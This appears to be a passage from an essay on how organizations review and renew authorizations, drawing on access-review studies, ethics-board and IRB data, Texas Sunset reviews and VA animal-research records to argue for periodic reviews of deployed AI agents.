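The clearest numbers on routine approval come from reviews of employees' access to computer systems. Managers periodically check their staff's permissions and remove those that nobody needs. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger et al., 2024) cites a real case in which reviewers revoked 1.2 percent of permissions. Ten experts interviewed for the paper estimated that 22.8 percent of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive.

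By these figures, about 228 of every 1,000 permissions should be removed, and reviewers remove 12. Even if all 12 removals were correct, the reviewers would have caught only about one in 19 excessive permissions. The estimate comes from a handful of experts rather than from the organization in the case, so the true ratio could be quite different. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the reviewers could be considered careful.

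A high approval rate alone would be weak evidence that renewal is routine, since most systems may deserve it. *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations* reports that a Thai ethics committee gave simple approval to 62.8 percent of clinical studies at continuing review and to none at first review. Easier approval was to be expected, because continuing studies had already been through one round of corrections. The committee still refused 7 percent of clinical studies at continuing review, compared with about 2 percent of all first submissions.

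Baumer and colleagues explain why approval is the safe choice for a manager. Somebody who wrongly loses a permission can't work the next morning and knows whom to blame, but probably nobody notices a permission that was wrongly kept, and everyone who approved it in earlier years shares the responsibility. The reviewer of an invoice agent faces the same incentives, because stopping or downgrading the agent could anger suppliers now, while renewing it might allow a fraud next spring.

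Past spending adds to the pressure to renew. A company that paid $300,000 to install the agent will not get the money back by renewing its authorization, so the sum should not affect the decision. But the executive who approved the purchase may have to explain that purchase if the company stops using the agent, which is another reason for someone else to decide.

Tired or uninterested reviewers also approve too much. Some organizations hold access reviews quarterly instead of once a year because so few managers take part that a single review might fail. This gives the same managers four times the work. Trivial requests also take up reviewers' attention. *Ten years of Central IRB review*, about the US ethics board for a network of stroke trials, reports that 29 of 48 approved changes sampled from one trial concerned only site personnel. The board now leaves most of these changes to the hospitals.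 A company could likewise let engineers handle a new log format without involving the yearly reviewer.

In an experiment by Baumer and colleagues, people rejected more permissions when "reject" was the default, but the extra rejections were not better chosen. The 102 participants, mostly students, each reviewed 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department. Exactly half of the permissions were excessive. People who started with "reject" already selected kept 51.8 percent, and those with no default kept 57.8 percent. About 23 percent of the permissions that the "reject" group kept were excessive, compared with 21 percent in the group with no default, a difference that could easily be chance.

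The students had no colleagues who might object to their decisions, so the experiment may be weak evidence of how a default would affect a manager under pressure. It does suggest that an expiry date can force a decision without improving the reviewer's judgement.

### Research that no longer needs a yearly review

One way to reduce reviewer fatigue is to require fewer reviews. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, used to require ethics boards to review every continuing study they oversaw at least once a year. The revised rule in the Federal Register (2017) ended this requirement for most minimal-risk studies unless the reviewer writes down why further review would protect people. It also ended yearly review for riskier studies once only data analysis or the collection of routine clinical results remains. Researchers must still report unexpected problems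 and get approval for changes.

The government estimated that boards carried out 108,873 quick yearly reviews of this kind. It expected other changes to eliminate about a quarter of them and the new exemption to eliminate 40,773 more. The exemption would save about $17 million a year, or roughly $430 per review. Writing justifications for the reviews that continued would cost nearly $5 million. The estimate included no cost for problems that a discontinued review would have caught.

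Of about 120 public comments on the proposal, some 95 supported it and 15 opposed it. The opponents argued that a yearly review lets an institution reconsider risks and discover changes that nobody had approved. The argument about unapproved changes is stronger for AI agents than for most minimal-risk research, because an agent, unlike a questionnaire, can change itself.

The government had also proposed a yearly confirmation that each study was still running and unchanged. It dropped the idea after some commenters complained that the paperwork would cancel out the savings. Software can produce most of that confirmation for an AI agent from the exported settings, so the company should keep the yearly requirement.

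A low-risk agent could then have a full review every two or three years, with earlier reviews after incidents or material changes. Under the interval formula for federal systems, the interval can be twice as long for work with a quarter of the expected damage. The reviewer should reconsider the interval at each review. *Technical specifications for ethics review of human stem cell research* calls for committees to do this, though it keeps yearly review as the minimum frequency.

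### What a review changes without a refusal

Defenders of renewals can reply that counting refusals is the wrong way to judge reviews, because an owner who knows that a review is coming may fix problems beforehand, and a reviewer can demand changes without stopping the system.

Texas has the longest record, with 603 reviews by its Sunset Advisory Commission since 1977. The state has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, or 7 percent of the reviews, and closed another 54 while transferring or merging their work. Yet 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the Legislature since 2001 have become law. In 2025, for example, the prison department had to plan how to get inmates into rehabilitation programs sooner.

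The commission also credits itself with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, but some of the changes might have happened anyway. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, argues that special interests have used the process to enlarge agencies. The Legislature must pass a bill to keep an agency open, so people try to add their own proposals to that bill. Something similar could happen when an owner adds three new tools to a renewal request that the company has to approve because it relies on the system.

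Ethics boards also ask for changes far more often than they reject proposals. An Italian committee rejected 20 of 822 trial proposals, or 2.4 percent, but sent back 45.5 percent for revision, according to *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that the committee rejected none of 138 applications and asked for improvements in 62. These were mainly first reviews, when changes are easiest to make. Many of the Italian revisions were legal or administrative, so the figures don't show how much safer the trials became.

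The best evidence about renewals comes from animal research at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews* (Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen, 2016) uses records from about 75 facilities whose committees had to keep reviewing each project. The share of these reviews that lapsed fell from 5.6 percent in 2011 to 2.7 percent in 2015. Among investigators whose review had lapsed, the share who continued their research fell from 47.2 percent in 2012 to 7.4 percent in 2015.

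An expired permission therefore did little to stop work in 2012, but researchers' compliance improved greatly while the department was collecting the figures. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the measurement. The figures also measure only whether researchers followed the review process, so they don't show whether the animals were treated better.

A company can gather more direct evidence by recording what each renewal changed and checking a year later whether the problem came back. It should also record what owners fixed in the month before the review. Those repairs may be the review's main benefit, and if they aren't recorded, the file will show only a system with nothing wrong.
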